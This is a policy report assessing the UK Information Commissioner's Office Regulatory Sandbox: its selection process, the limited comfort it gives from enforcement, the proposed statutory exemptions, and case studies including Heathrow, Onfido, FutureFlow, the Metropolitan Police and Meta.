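# The UK Information Commissioner's Office Regulatory Sandbox: Assessments and Criticisms

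## What is the ICO sandbox, and who gets into it?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the UK's data protection regulator. It oversees how companies, charities and public bodies use information about identifiable people, mainly under the UK GDPR, the country's principal data protection law, and the Data Protection Act 2018. It also regulates freedom of information. On 30 September 2026, the Information Commission took over its functions. By law, one person, the Information Commissioner, had held all the old body's powers, whereas the new body's executive and non-executive members share responsibility for decisions. The regulator's role and powers stay the same, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). This report calls both bodies the ICO.

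Since 2019 the ICO has run the Regulatory Sandbox, a free advisory service for organisations developing new uses of personal data. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator works with selected organisations while they develop or test something new. The best-known model comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms and can relax some of its own rules for a firm during a test. The ICO cannot do this. The *Response to the ICO call for views on creating a “Regulatory Sandbox”* (2018) from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) pointed out that data protection law gave the ICO no power to grant exemptions. CIPL is a think tank inside the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, funded by the firm and, in 2018, by 65 member companies.

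A member of the sandbox team works with each participant for months, drawing on ICO specialists and commenting on the participant's documents. The team member also gives "steers", which are informal, non-binding advice on how the law applies to the project. The ICO also offers a conditional assurance about enforcement.

### From expression of interest to exit

A project starts with an expression of interest. The ICO reviews each one and invites organisations with innovative proposals in its current areas of focus to an engagement call, where staff ask about the public benefit and the legal problems the organisation wants help with. An organisation sees the application form only after a successful call. Staff then score the application on its fit with the areas of focus, on innovation and on public benefit. A score of 1 for innovation or public benefit means automatic rejection.

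These tests are broad. Innovation includes applying new knowledge to make an existing product work better or on a larger scale. Under the ICO's *Assessing applications to the Sandbox*, public benefit can be of any kind, and even a back-office system qualifies if the applicant can show that the public eventually gains, for instance through efficiency savings. A large gain for a few people counts as much as a small gain for many. Few serious applicants can fail a test like that, so the choice of focus areas and the ICO's limited capacity probably determine much of the selection. The ICO will not take on a project whose needs it cannot meet, and a newcomer may have to wait for an existing participant to leave.

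According to the ICO's *What will happen if our application to the Sandbox is successful?*, a successful applicant either starts at once or joins a waiting list. It signs terms and conditions, and within four weeks of a first meeting, it and the ICO agree on a sandbox plan, which lists the questions and tasks they will work through. The applicant must also have an exit plan ready to protect the people whose data it uses. If it employs former ICO staff, or has close ties to anyone on the sandbox team or the assessment panel, the ICO considers case by case whether extra safeguards are needed.

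Participants' plans differ a good deal. Jisc, which serves British universities and colleges, was writing a code of practice on using data about student activity to improve student support. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021) describes how the sandbox team helped Jisc with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment of risks to people, which the law requires when those risks are likely to be high. Jisc turned the DPIA into a template for universities, with guidance on choosing a legal basis for the analysis. Cancer Awareness Trust, which was building a free digital guide for people affected by cancer, entered in April 2024. Its plan covered an ethical framework for generative AI in health and ways of anonymising data for research.

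At the end of a project, the ICO consults the participant and publishes an exit report summarising the work. The ICO's report on the trust's project, *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026), came out in March 2026. The trust had gone into liquidation by then, so the report concentrates on lessons for others.

The rules allow engagements of eight weeks to 12 months, but some appear to take longer. The ICO's *Current projects* listed five participants in January 2026, three of whom had entered in 2024: the trust, the Metropolitan Police with a project on genetic genealogy, and Animorph, a co-operative making a smart-glasses app for people with dementia. Unless the list was out of date or the ICO had paused the time limit, all three had exceeded it, the trust by about nine months. Late exits can delay entry for other organisations.

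### The 2019 trial and the changes after it

The ICO consulted on the sandbox in autumn 2018 and opened a trial, the "beta phase", to applicants at the end of March 2019. A product had to use personal data in an innovative way, demonstrably benefit the public, and operate in a "grey area" of data protection law, where it is unclear how the rules apply. Beyond these three criteria, the ICO kept its areas of interest wide so as not to limit demand.

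The ICO received 64 applications according to a blog post it wrote just after the May deadline (ICO, 2019), and 65 according to its later review. Staff scored them and drew up a shortlist, from which an internal panel chose ten organisations, or about 15% of applicants. The ICO had meant them to stay for 12 months at most, but the pandemic delayed them all, and nine of the ten left between June 2020 and March 2021.

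The ten places went to a mixed group. FutureFlow, a start-up, monitored flows of money to detect financial crime, and Onfido was studying bias in software that checks people's identity. At least half of the places went to large institutions: Heathrow Airport (with a facial recognition project), the drug company Novartis, NHS Digital, the Greater London Authority and the housing ministry. When the ICO had earlier asked organisations to register their interest, about half of the responses came from micro-organisations and a quarter from larger bodies, according to DataIQ's *ICO reveals regulatory sandbox as beta phase opens*. Larger bodies took a bigger share of the places than of the early interest, but ten places are too few to establish a bias, and early interest is a loose guide to who later applied.

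Some applicants complained that the form had no word limits, and they wanted the ICO to screen organisations before they put a lot of work into a bid that might fail. The ICO responded by adding the expression of interest and the engagement call, which let it sort proposals before anyone fills in the full form. It also replaced the single intake with what it calls a "roll on, roll off" model, taking organisations as they meet its brief and as staff become free.

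The third change was to narrow the range of project topics. When the sandbox reopened in November 2020, the ICO sought projects on data sharing or on the Children's code, its rules for online services that children are likely to use. In 2021 it added privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse or share data while revealing less about individuals, and distributed ledgers, the technology behind digital currencies. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* (2024) lists the areas from autumn 2023 as emerging technologies, biometrics and "exceptional innovations". The grey-area test is no longer one of the scored criteria, although staff still ask about legal difficulties on the call and when drawing up the plan.

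For 2021/22 the ICO used rolling admission, taking expressions of interest first come, first served and then putting successful applicants on a waiting list, according to *The regulatory sandbox*, a note by the law firm Wedlake Bell. In 2024 the ICO again set a closing date, with a waiting list for when places ran out, according to *Apply now for 2024 Regulatory Sandbox* (2024), which was addressed to businesses in Northern Ireland. A queue is simple and cheap to run, but it favours organisations that hear about the scheme early, which are likely to be those that already employ someone to follow the regulator's work.

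### How many organisations it reaches

The ICO's *Objective 2*, the chapter on innovation in its 2025/26 annual report, credits the sandbox with helping more than 25 organisations, but the ICO's own lists add up to 35 entrants by February 2026. Its review of the trial names ten participants, the Insights Report names another 14, and the log of entries in the ICO's *Latest news*, combined with the lists of current projects, adds 11 more. The annual figure may cover only finished projects, but the chapter does not explain it. Some entrants were groups. A set of banks counts as one entrant, as does the Betting and Gaming Council, which brought six gambling operators with it.

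| Period | New entrants | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (trial) | 10 | Heathrow Airport, NHS Digital |
| Late 2020 and 2021 | 9 | Yoti, Gambling Commission, Our Future Health |
| 2022 | 5 | Crisis, Thames Valley Police |
| 2023 | 1 | Department for Education |
| 2024 | 7 | Meta, West Yorkshire Police, Animorph |
| 2025 | 2 | IDUN Technologies, Tribela |
| 2026 (to February) | 1 | Zebbingo |

The sandbox has taken 35 entrants in about six and a half years, or between five and six a year. The annual report's figure would put the rate nearer four. Recent intake has been slower still, with only three organisations joining in the 17 months after September 2024. They were IDUN, which makes earbuds that record brain activity; Tribela, a social media platform for young people; and Zebbingo, which has a project on designing AI around children. The annual report chapter gives no figure for sandbox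 staff, so it is hard to tell whether the team's size, the length of the projects or a shortage of suitable applicants limits intake. It is also unclear whether the trial's 15% held in later years, because the ICO's later reviews count participants but not applicants.

The FCA's sandbox is a rough comparison. The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, shows that it accepted 168 of 578 applications up to the end of 2022, or 29%. In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 of 142, about 10%, though some decisions may still be pending. The ICO's trial was therefore strict for its time but would look ordinary now. The difference in volume matters more. The FCA accepted 168 firms from one industry in its first six and a half years, while the ICO accepted 35 entrants over a similar period, even though it could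 draw on the whole economy.

### Selection and competition

The sandbox is open to the complaint that it is unfair, because it gives a few organisations months of free access to the people who interpret the law, while their competitors pay lawyers or guess how the law applies. Of eight participants who answered a survey for the Insights Report, two estimated that they had saved between £100,000 and £499,999, and another two between £20,000 and £49,999. Even the lower range could cover part of a salary at a start-up.

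Participants can also gain commercially. The ICO told FutureFlow that its platform appeared likely to process transaction data securely and lawfully, and says this view helped the company develop partnerships with other organisations. A rival with an equally lawful product had no such statement to show. Large companies can benefit too. In July 2024 the sandbox admitted Meta, the owner of Facebook, which according to the ICO wanted to explore a more private way of measuring whether online advertising works. Meta could easily have paid for advice, so anyone defending its admission has to argue that the public learned something from the project that it would not have learned otherwise.

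CIPL's 2018 submission asked for "clear, objective and transparent criteria", partly to avoid the risk of anti-competitive "favouritism", and urged the ICO to admit a mix of private, public and voluntary bodies, large and small, incumbents and newcomers. The warning carries some weight as an admission because CIPL supported the scheme and its funders were potential applicants. Those funders also stood to gain from the terms of entry. CIPL suggested giving some priority to organisations that could demonstrate a high degree of accountability in their handling of data, a test that a multinational with a compliance department would pass more easily than a firm of five people.

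The academic study *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that financial technology sandboxes often select firms by how innovative they are, and argues that judging this is well outside regulators' usual skills. Spain's pilot AI sandbox gave a 20% weight to the degree of innovation or technical complexity when selecting participants. The same concern applies to the ICO, whose staff are experts in data protection but must score projects such as a brain-sensing earbud or a cryptographic advertising system for novelty.

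The ICO publishes its selection criteria and explains how it judges public benefit, which on paper meets most of what CIPL asked for. It is harder to check how the ICO applies the criteria, because its public log lists only the organisations that joined the sandbox, not all those that applied.

The ICO can also point to lessons from the sandbox that it has shared publicly. Work with Yoti, a company that estimates people's ages from their faces, led the ICO to amend its public guidance on when biometric data falls into the category that the law protects most strictly. FlyingBinary, which was building an online service for people with conditions such as eating disorders, contributed to the ICO's framework for weighing the best interests of children. Competitors can use both for free, but the participants still have a head start because they received the advice months or years before the guidance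 appeared. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025) cautions that sandbox exit reports in general may achieve little unless the regulator spreads the lessons and builds them into its wider work.

Organisations outside the sandbox can get help from the ICO in other ways. Its Innovation Advice service answers novel data protection questions within 15 working days, and its Innovation Hub mentors groups of innovators. CIPL regards these services as quicker and cheaper than a sandbox project, and argues that regulators should be highly selective about who enters sandboxes because they take so much staff time. The services are a good answer to the criticism that the ICO leaves most innovators with nothing, but a weaker answer to the criticism of unequal treatment, because a written reply to one question is much less help than a year of shared work on a product.

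It is unclear how much the inequality distorts competition. CIPL lists "perceptions of inequity" among the challenges for sandboxes, citing a 2020 article by Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell on the risk of "regulatory privilege", but it names no firm that lost business because a rival got in. The ICO sandbox takes five or six entrants a year, spread across policing, health, gambling and advertising, so direct rivals will seldom be affected. The low number of entrants is the more serious weakness, which the ICO has begun to address. In a letter to ministers, the ICO (2026) said it had secured government funding to identify improvements to the sandbox. UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026) reported that in July the ICO promised a faster service with clearer conclusions for participants. Faster projects would free places sooner, even without more staff.

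## How much legal protection does participation give?

The ICO calls its conditional assurance to participants "comfort from enforcement". It sets out the details in a standard entry letter, which the participant signs together with terms and conditions.

The assurance applies to a participant that inadvertently breaks data protection law while developing or testing its product in the sandbox. The ICO undertakes not to move straight to enforcement. It will talk to the participant first, establish the facts, and only then decide whether to act. It also expects that enforcement would be unlikely to be appropriate where the participant:

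1. tried to identify risks and put suitable protections in place;
2. reports any actual or potential breach of data protection law to the ICO immediately;
3. has acted on any steers the ICO gave during the project;
4. stops the processing in question ("processing" is the legal term for almost any use of personal data); and
5. deals with the ICO's concerns promptly and satisfactorily.

A participant presumably has to meet all five conditions, because the list joins them with "and". The ICO is slightly firmer in its guidance for successful applicants, where it says enforcement is "very unlikely" if a participant reports a data breach and is keeping to its entry letter.

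The third condition is in tension with clause 1.10, which says that a participant does not have to follow the ICO's advice. A participant that ignores a steer falls outside the five circumstances, and the ICO warns that it may then have to consider using its powers. Following steers is therefore close to compulsory for anyone who wants the comfort. Under the fourth condition, a company whose product depends on the disputed processing has to halt the product while the legality of that processing is in dispute.

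### The limits of the comfort

The law applies in full throughout. A participant may use personal data only for a pilot, internal development, testing or demonstration, and must tell the ICO before any pilot or test that involves it. The comfort covers only the product in the application. Sandbox staff do not look for problems elsewhere in the organisation, but if they come across a reportable breach, they will tell the participant to report it in the usual way.

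The ICO's steers to participants do not bind it. They are based on what the participant has told it and on the law at the time, and the ICO can change its mind when it learns more, when a court rules or when its own policy changes. But it says it would "have regard to" views it gave in the sandbox before taking action. Courts can disagree with those views, other regulators can act independently, and third parties such as customers keep all their rights.

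The ICO also accepts almost no liability to participants. It promises to use reasonable skill and care, but excludes liability in contract and negligence for its opinions and for delays, except where the law forbids this, as with fraud. If a company has to rebuild its product because it relied on mistaken ICO feedback, the company pays. The ICO therefore tells participants not to treat its feedback as a substitute for independent legal advice.

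The protection is also easy to lose. Either side can end the project on two weeks' written notice, and the ICO can end it immediately for a conflict of interest, a serious breach of the terms or conduct likely to bring the ICO into disrepute. The ICO can also amend the terms on reasonable notice. After a participant leaves, the ICO promises only to take its participation into account. That participation can count for or against the company, because the ICO says it is more likely to take enforcement action if it discovers that a participant withheld important information.

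When one organisation leads a group, the ICO has a relationship only with the leader. The other members may therefore have no comfort of their own, which matters for a trade body that brings in several companies.

The ICO is this cautious because it has no power to grant exemptions and must rely on its ordinary discretion over enforcement, which a public body generally cannot give up in advance under English public law. A participant facing a fine might still invoke the letter under the doctrine of "legitimate expectation", by which courts sometimes hold public bodies to clear promises. The promise to talk first is probably clear enough for that, but the statement about the five circumstances is so hedged that it would be much harder to rely on.

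### The 2019 statement of regulatory comfort

When the trial opened, the ICO offered "some comfort from enforcement action" and, where feasible, more public reassurance that new products complied with the law, according to WiredGov's *The ICO Regulatory Sandbox is now open for applications*. When they left, early participants could also ask for a "statement of regulatory comfort", which gave the ICO's view of their compliance based on the information it had seen.

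Comfort from enforcement deals with accidents during testing, whereas the exit statement concerned the product the company was about to launch. The statement was therefore worth more to an investor or a customer, even though it was neither a certificate nor binding. The ICO's favourable view of FutureFlow's platform helped the company to find partners, which suggests how valuable such a statement could be.

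The current terms contain no such statement. The terms and the entry letter make up the whole agreement, so new participants have no right to ask for one. They also may not suggest publicly that the ICO has accepted their product as compliant. The ICO appears to have dropped the statement as a standard offer, though it can still express a view on compliance in its feedback or in an exit report. In July 2026 it promised participants clearer conclusions, which may bring back something similar.

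### A pilot without a lawful basis

Suppose a bank joins the sandbox to test software that reads customers' transactions to identify those heading for financial trouble. Its pilot covers 2,000 customers, some at its Dublin branch. The UK GDPR requires a "lawful basis", one of a short list of legal grounds, for any use of personal data, and the bank relies on consent. Halfway through, sandbox staff notice that customers could not refuse without losing their overdrafts. Consent on those terms is not freely given, and no other ground fits, so the pilot has been unlawful since its first day.

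The ICO could order the bank to stop, or fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the mistake was honest, the ICO would start by talking to the bank. It would probably take no further action if the bank had assessed the risks, followed the ICO's steers, reported the problem at once, halted the pilot and dealt with the data as the ICO asked. If the bank carried on after the warning, it would struggle to argue that the breach was inadvertent. The duty to report is wider in the sandbox than in ordinary law. The 72-hour legal deadline applies to security failures such as lost or leaked data, not to a missing lawful basis, but the sandbox entry letter covers any actual or potential breach of data protection law.

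The case would be harder if the ICO had earlier told the bank that its approach to consent looked sound. The ICO would take that advice into account, and it seems very unlikely to fine a company for following it in good faith. But the terms would not prevent a fine, and the bank could not recover the cost of the failed pilot.

An affected customer could complain to the bank and to the ICO, or sue the bank for compensation for financial loss or distress. The bank could not use its participation in the sandbox as a defence. The ICO can require a participant to have arrangements for compensating people who lose out from a test, but customers are not parties to the sandbox terms and cannot enforce them.

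The FCA could investigate whether the bank had treated its customers fairly under FCA rules. The ICO's comfort does not bind the FCA, and the terms allow the ICO to give the FCA even confidential information from the sandbox where that helps the ICO do its job.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission could investigate the Dublin part of the pilot under the EU's version of the GDPR, order it to stop and impose its own fine. The ICO's feedback covers UK law only, and its benefits apply only to a product offered in the UK. In its January 2026 update to ministers, the ICO spoke of the UK as a place for AI developers to test ideas before entering the European market. That ambition is handicapped because the ICO's assurances would not protect developers in the EU.

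### Too weak for investors, or too lenient?

For an investor, the comfort ends before the largest risks arise. A pilot has few users and does limited damage. After launch, thousands of people may have claims, and a company has more to lose from an order to stop. CIPL (2025) argues that organisations need legal and regulatory certainty to bring new technologies to market responsibly. Commenting on the AI Growth Lab, a separate government plan for AI sandboxes, Luke Scanlon of the law firm Pinsent Masons said that businesses would be more likely to invest significantly if they knew who was liable when something went wrong. The ICO's terms do specify who is liable, and they assign nearly all liability to the participant.

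The sandbox's protection may add little to the leniency that any co-operative company can expect. When the ICO decides on a fine, data protection law already requires it to weigh whether the breach was deliberate, what the company did to limit the harm and how well it co-operated. A company outside the sandbox that quickly admitted a breach and stopped it would have a good case for leniency too. The sandbox adds a promise of talks before enforcement and a record of what the ICO advised. For most participants, the advice is probably the better protection, since it may prevent a breach. More than 60 organisations applied in 2019 although the scheme offered only "some comfort". Many may have come for the free advice.

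The opposite worry concerns the people in the pilot. They can still sue, but suing is expensive, and most people depend on the regulator to enforce the law for them. They may not know that the ICO has promised a gentler response to the company testing a product on them, because a participant needs the ICO's written consent before telling anyone, including its customers, that it is in the sandbox. The ICO publishes participants' names on its website, but few customers will read it.

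This worry applies less to the present scheme than it first appears. The comfort covers only inadvertent breaches, and a company has to stop the unlawful processing to benefit. The scheme loses some deterrence, since a company that expects forgiveness may check its plans less carefully, but it reduces that danger by requiring companies to have looked for risks beforehand. The scheme is weaker on compensation. The ICO decides case by case whether to require it, and could do more for people, with little drawback, by requiring it for every pilot that uses real personal data.

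The EU AI Act handles the same conflict differently. Under Article 57, a company in an AI sandbox that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the Act. This immunity can extend to other laws, including data protection law, if the authority responsible for them actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance. The company remains liable for damage to third parties. The ICO's letter does not provide this certainty about fines. The EU immunity comes from legislation, so the ICO could not copy it by rewriting its terms.

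### The proposed statutory sandbox

The ICO has been seeking legislation that would go further than the sandbox. In January 2025 it wrote to the Prime Minister with commitments on economic growth. The ICO said a year later that one of these was to seek an "experimentation regime" that would exempt businesses from specific requirements for a limited time while they tested new ideas. In the January letter, the ICO (2025) also promised a single set of rules for organisations developing or using AI and said it would support making them a statutory code of practice. A code would apply to every developer, including the great majority that will never enter a sandbox.

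The exemption scheme became known as the Statutory Regulatory Sandbox. The Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body that works to speed up the approval of new technologies, paid for feasibility and design work. According to a contract notice (ICO, 2026), the ICO hired a small consultancy, The Public Service Consultants, to build an economic evidence base for the proposal. The three-month contract was worth £79,873 and ended in February 2026.

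The ICO published its findings on 30 July 2026. According to MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026), it concluded that the scheme was feasible but would need an Act of Parliament and safeguards for the ICO's independence and for individual rights. UKTN reported that the ICO sees two gaps in existing sandboxes. They offer limited room to test on real personal data where a project is in tension with the basic principles of data protection, and they are poorly suited to problems that require several regulators to balance different risks. The ICO also said that public trust would need serious attention, and left the next step to the government.

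Demand for the scheme looks small. *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports an ICO estimate that about 36 organisations could use it through 2040. If it opened in 2027, that would mean two or three a year, roughly half the average intake of the existing sandbox. The ICO still expects "significant" benefits. With so few users, these would have to come from a few very successful products, or from changes to the law that are extended to everyone else after a test. A 14-year forecast of such benefits is fragile because one or two successes could account for most of the total.

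The ICO's current comfort offers some forbearance after an accidental breach, whereas the statutory scheme would let a company get permission in advance to do something the law would otherwise forbid. If the bank in the example had an exemption from the lawful basis rule, its pilot would not break UK data protection law on that point, and its customers might have no claim unless Parliament had preserved one. This makes the worry about leniency much stronger, because the company would gain the certainty investors want partly because the people in the test had lost a right. Any Act should therefore at least follow the EU approach and preserve the right to compensation. The Irish regulator could still act exactly as before.

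### The Regulating for Growth Bill and the AI Growth Lab

Ministers want broader powers of the same kind. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, included a Regulating for Growth Bill. The Bill would let businesses test new technologies in live markets under relaxed rules, and the government could permanently remove some requirements if the trials succeeded, according to Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*. The AI Growth Lab, the AI part of the programme, would bring several regulators together to test products that span their fields. That would address the second gap the ICO identified, and the ICO offered its July findings partly as a contribution to the Bill and the lab.

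The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), guidance for businesses published in July, sets out how the powers would work. The government would identify a law that blocks an innovation and legislate for a sandbox, and businesses would then apply. They would agree safeguards, run the test under supervision and supply evidence, which the government would use to decide whether to seek a permanent change. A start-up with a year's funding could run out of money before applications open. The guidance reserves the term "regulatory sandbox" for schemes that modify or disapply rules, so by that definition the ICO's present service is an "advisory sandbox".

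This order of events helps to explain the ICO's concern about its independence. The government, rather than the data protection regulator, would choose which laws to relax and which changes to keep. A permanent change would also affect far more people than a test, so the 36 users expected under the ICO's own proposal are a poor guide to how many people exemptions might eventually affect.

The safeguards the government promises are still general: time limits, the ability to stop a test, regulatory oversight and clear responsibilities. The guidance mentions neither data protection nor compensation. In the House of Lords in March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the "red lines", the rules no sandbox could modify. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the AI Growth Lab would have safeguards built in (Hansard, 2026). Parliament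 could also make data protection rules, such as the right to compensation or the need for a lawful basis, red lines.

On 7 September 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, said the new powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). The Treasury's examples were innovative medical treatments, delivery robots, defence technologies and autonomous vessels. At least the first two would probably involve personal data, since treatments generate health records and delivery robots generally navigate with cameras.

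## Does the sandbox legitimise contested technologies or bring the regulator too close to firms?

Customers, investors or the public may take a place in the sandbox as a sign that the regulator approves of the product, although the terms do not promise approval. This effect would matter most for technologies that many people distrust, such as facial recognition. Another worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to put the interests of those it regulates above the public's. Either problem can occur without the other, since a company could use the ICO's name to promote itself after receiving strict advice, and the ICO could be lenient with a company that never mentioned the sandbox.

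Scholars have raised both worries about sandboxes in general, mostly those in finance. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska use the word "riskwashing" for the way a financial technology sandbox can make a risky product look safe. Their argument applies only partly to the ICO because it concerns financial regulators, some of which relax their rules during a test. The ICO's sandbox can still make a risky product look safe, because outsiders can see that the regulator looked at the product but not how closely, or at which parts.

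### Trading on the regulator's name

The ICO forbids participants to imply that it has approved their products, but it has promoted the sandbox partly by saying that participation brings trust. It offered public reassurance in 2019, and in its 2021 review of the trial it listed "increased consumer trust" among the benefits, reasoning that people see participants as accountable and proactive. Consumers can hardly trust a company more for being in the sandbox unless they take its participation as a sign in its favour.

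Participants have publicised their place in the sandbox. In *Cancer Platform are now participants of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) Regulatory Sandbox*, the Cancer Awareness Trust told future users that taking part demonstrated its commitment to a proactive approach to privacy. This is probably within the rules because it describes the charity's attitude rather than its compliance, but few users would notice the difference.

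### Heathrow and consent by boarding pass

In October 2018, months before the sandbox opened, Heathrow (2018) announced a £50 million plan to use facial recognition at each point of a departing passenger's journey. In the version that entered the sandbox, a camera at the bag drop would compare the passenger's face with the picture on the passport chip, and another at the gate would recognise the face again. Data protection law gives special protection to face data used to identify people, and the ICO advised Heathrow that it would probably need passengers' explicit consent. An immigration rule that required biometric checks on some passengers in shared departure lounges could not justify scanning everyone.

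Heathrow was already considering having passengers read a statement on a screen and press "yes". Because that takes time, it asked whether scanning a boarding pass could count as consent if signs said so. At a workshop in December 2019, ICO staff recognised that this might contradict the ICO's guidance, but they let Heathrow draw up a test plan and were open to updating the guidance if the method worked. After seeing the plan, they told Heathrow in February 2020 that the boarding-pass method was "still largely inadequate".

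On 10 March Heathrow said it would postpone further work on the boarding-pass method and use the on-screen statements for now. The next day Heathrow and the ICO agreed to end the project. The last objective in the sandbox plan had been to test the consent method on real passengers, so the postponement presumably left little to do. The ICO's exit report links the departure to this decision and not to the pandemic then spreading.

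The sandbox therefore stopped a design that the ICO thought unlawful before any passenger had used it. The ICO nevertheless ends its exit report warmly, crediting Heathrow with "a real commitment" to using technology compliantly and saying that the airport appears "on track" to start automating journeys. Surprisingly for a data protection regulator, it also suggests that the sandbox work could serve as evidence if airports wanted the law changed to let them process face data without consent.

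The law firm Slaughter and May's *ICO signals an extended runway for Heathrow's facial recognition plans* treated the report as a warning rather than an approval. It said organisations need clear procedures for explicit consent, even where these slow customers down.

The project could still have lent facial recognition some legitimacy in another way. The sandbox plan covered who was responsible for the data, which legal grounds applied and how to collect consent, but not whether an airport should be scanning faces to shorten queues at all. A service built around a company's own proposal tends to take that proposal as given and advise mostly on how to carry it out properly.

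### How caveats disappeared for Onfido and FutureFlow

Onfido checks people's identities remotely by comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document. It recognised that its software probably did not work equally well on all faces, and it wanted to measure and reduce the bias. To do this, it labelled images by the country that issued each person's document.

The ICO concluded that Onfido was legally responsible for the data it used to train its software, even though the images came from clients. The face data did not count as specially protected during training, because Onfido was not using it to identify anyone. The labels were specially protected because they were likely to reveal racial or ethnic origin, but Onfido could probably rely on a provision that allows organisations to monitor equality of treatment. In its exit report, the ICO found it "likely" that Onfido had complied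 with the law, a view it limited to the bias research.

Onfido's time in the sandbox did not settle how to inform the people whose photographs it used. Someone opening a bank account may never see Onfido's name, and so may not learn that the company is training software on their face. Onfido's contracts required its clients to tell people. The ICO acknowledged this effort, identified no further steps for the company to take, and said it was still developing its thinking on such notices.

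Onfido's announcement was less careful. The company said the ICO had concluded that biometric data was not specially protected where the processing did not require anyone to be identified, and that its use in training Onfido's AI was therefore "not subject to heightened restrictions" under the GDPR. The quoted phrase does not appear in the ICO's report. Onfido mentioned that data on ethnic origin needs extra safeguards, but left out the unresolved question about notices.

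In the trade press, Biometric Update's *Onfido's use of biometric data for bias research meets legal requirements* repeated Onfido's wording almost exactly, including the part about heightened restrictions, but attributed it to the ICO. Readers would have taken the company's interpretation for the regulator's finding. The headline also omitted the word "likely".

The ICO itself dropped the caveats when describing FutureFlow, a start-up with a platform for tracing financial crime. Its formal view of the platform was as hedged as its view of Onfido, since it rested on the information the ICO had seen and applied only to the platform as considered in the sandbox. But in its 2021 review, the ICO goes on to tell prospective partners that they can proceed "with the confidence that FutureFlow's operating model is compliant" with data protection law. The current sandbox terms ban participants, but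 not the ICO, from implying endorsement, so FutureFlow would have broken them by writing the same sentence.

Others had already drawn the same conclusion. *FutureFlow and further lessons from the ICO Sandbox*, a 2020 podcast episode from Privacy Laws & Business, opened by asking how the company had won the sandbox's confidence. A bank that worked with FutureFlow would still have been responsible for its own use of customers' data, and the ICO's advice was not binding, even on the ICO itself.

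The sandbox therefore has an endorsement effect, in that companies, journalists and on one occasion the ICO itself have presented qualified advice as something close to approval. The size of the effect is unknown, and no published survey appears to have tested whether customers trust a product more because it went through the sandbox. The ICO could reduce the risk with little extra work by checking participants' announcements against its own conclusions, since participants already need its written consent to publicise their involvement.

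### Genetic genealogy and the police

The Metropolitan Police project concerns a more contested technology. In investigative genetic genealogy, police take DNA from a crime scene or from unidentified remains and search for partial matches in a database that people use to trace their ancestors. They then build family trees from the matches to identify the person the DNA came from. The method became widely known through the hunt for California's "Golden State Killer". Police there had considered more than 8,000 potential suspects before they turned to a genealogy database, according to the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group (BFEG), which advises the Home Office. BFEG (2020) examined whether the method was feasible in the UK.

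IET's *The rising and controversial trend of catching killers using genetic genealogy* describes a technique that some have hailed as a success and others have challenged as unlawful. Much of the difficulty is that anyone who uploads a DNA sample also reveals something about siblings, cousins and children who never agreed to it.

The Met and its partners joined in July 2024 on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council. Their sandbox work covers which data protection rules would apply, who would be responsible for the data, and whether using the technique is proportionate and feasible. Heathrow's plan had no equivalent of that last question, so this project leaves more room for a finding that the technique is disproportionate or unfeasible. In November 2024, the ICO's *Privacy must still come first* (2024) raised concerns about third-party data, bias and security in genomics, including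 its use in solving crimes. The same announcement encouraged developers to join the sandbox.

The project's outcome is not public. The ICO still listed it as a current project in January 2026, did not include it among its exits for 2025, and had posted no exit report in its news log, whose latest entry dates from February 2026. These pages may be out of date, so the project may have finished since.

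The public can see that the regulator is involved but not what it has advised. On its project page, the ICO states that the technique "has been proven to be of investigative value" in missing persons and cold cases abroad. In the entry for Meta on the same page, it refers to "a huge amount of potential for everyone who uses the internet". Participants probably supplied much of this wording, since the ICO consults them on the descriptions it publishes. Such claims carry more weight on a regulator's website than on a police force's or a company's, and the ICO could easily attribute them to the participants.

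### Meta as participant and regulated company

Meta is a good test of regulatory capture because the ICO advised the company on one advertising product while policing its conduct on others. Between July 2024 and April 2025 the two worked on Privacy Preserving Attribution, a system for telling advertisers whether their adverts lead to sales. A person's device records which adverts the person has seen and matches them with later purchases. The device splits the result into two encrypted shares and sends them to two separate organisations, each able to decrypt only one. Together the organisations add up many people's results, add random noise to hide individuals, and send the advertiser a statistical report.

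Meta stood to gain a great deal if such a system did not need users' consent, but the ICO told it that consent was needed. Under the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), a company must usually get consent before it stores or reads information on someone's device, even if it stores the information only briefly. PECR exempts what is strictly necessary to provide a service, but the ICO judges necessity from the user's point of view, and users do not need anyone to measure adverts. The ICO also expected four of the system's five stages to involve personal data. Only the final report might be anonymous, if the safeguards worked.

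In its exit report, the ICO also warned that advertisers could misuse the system to single out individuals, that some web browsers might choose weak privacy settings, and that Meta's rules for other companies using the system could restrict its competitors. Meta was disappointed, and Figueiredo (2025), in *Meta questions UK ICO's stance after cookie alternative analysis*, reported its complaint that the sandbox should promote innovation and not just provide compliance advice. Meta would be unlikely to make that complaint about a regulator it had captured.

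The ICO also criticised Meta outside the sandbox. In a statement of 26 September 2025, the same month as the exit report, the ICO (2025) welcomed Meta's decision to ask users for consent to targeted adverts, and said that its old practice of including targeting in the standard terms for Facebook and Instagram was "not in line with UK law". Nothing in the statement connects this outcome with the sandbox project, which dealt with a different product. A sceptic could still object that the ICO had found a practice unlawful across two of the country's biggest social networks and was content with a promise to change.

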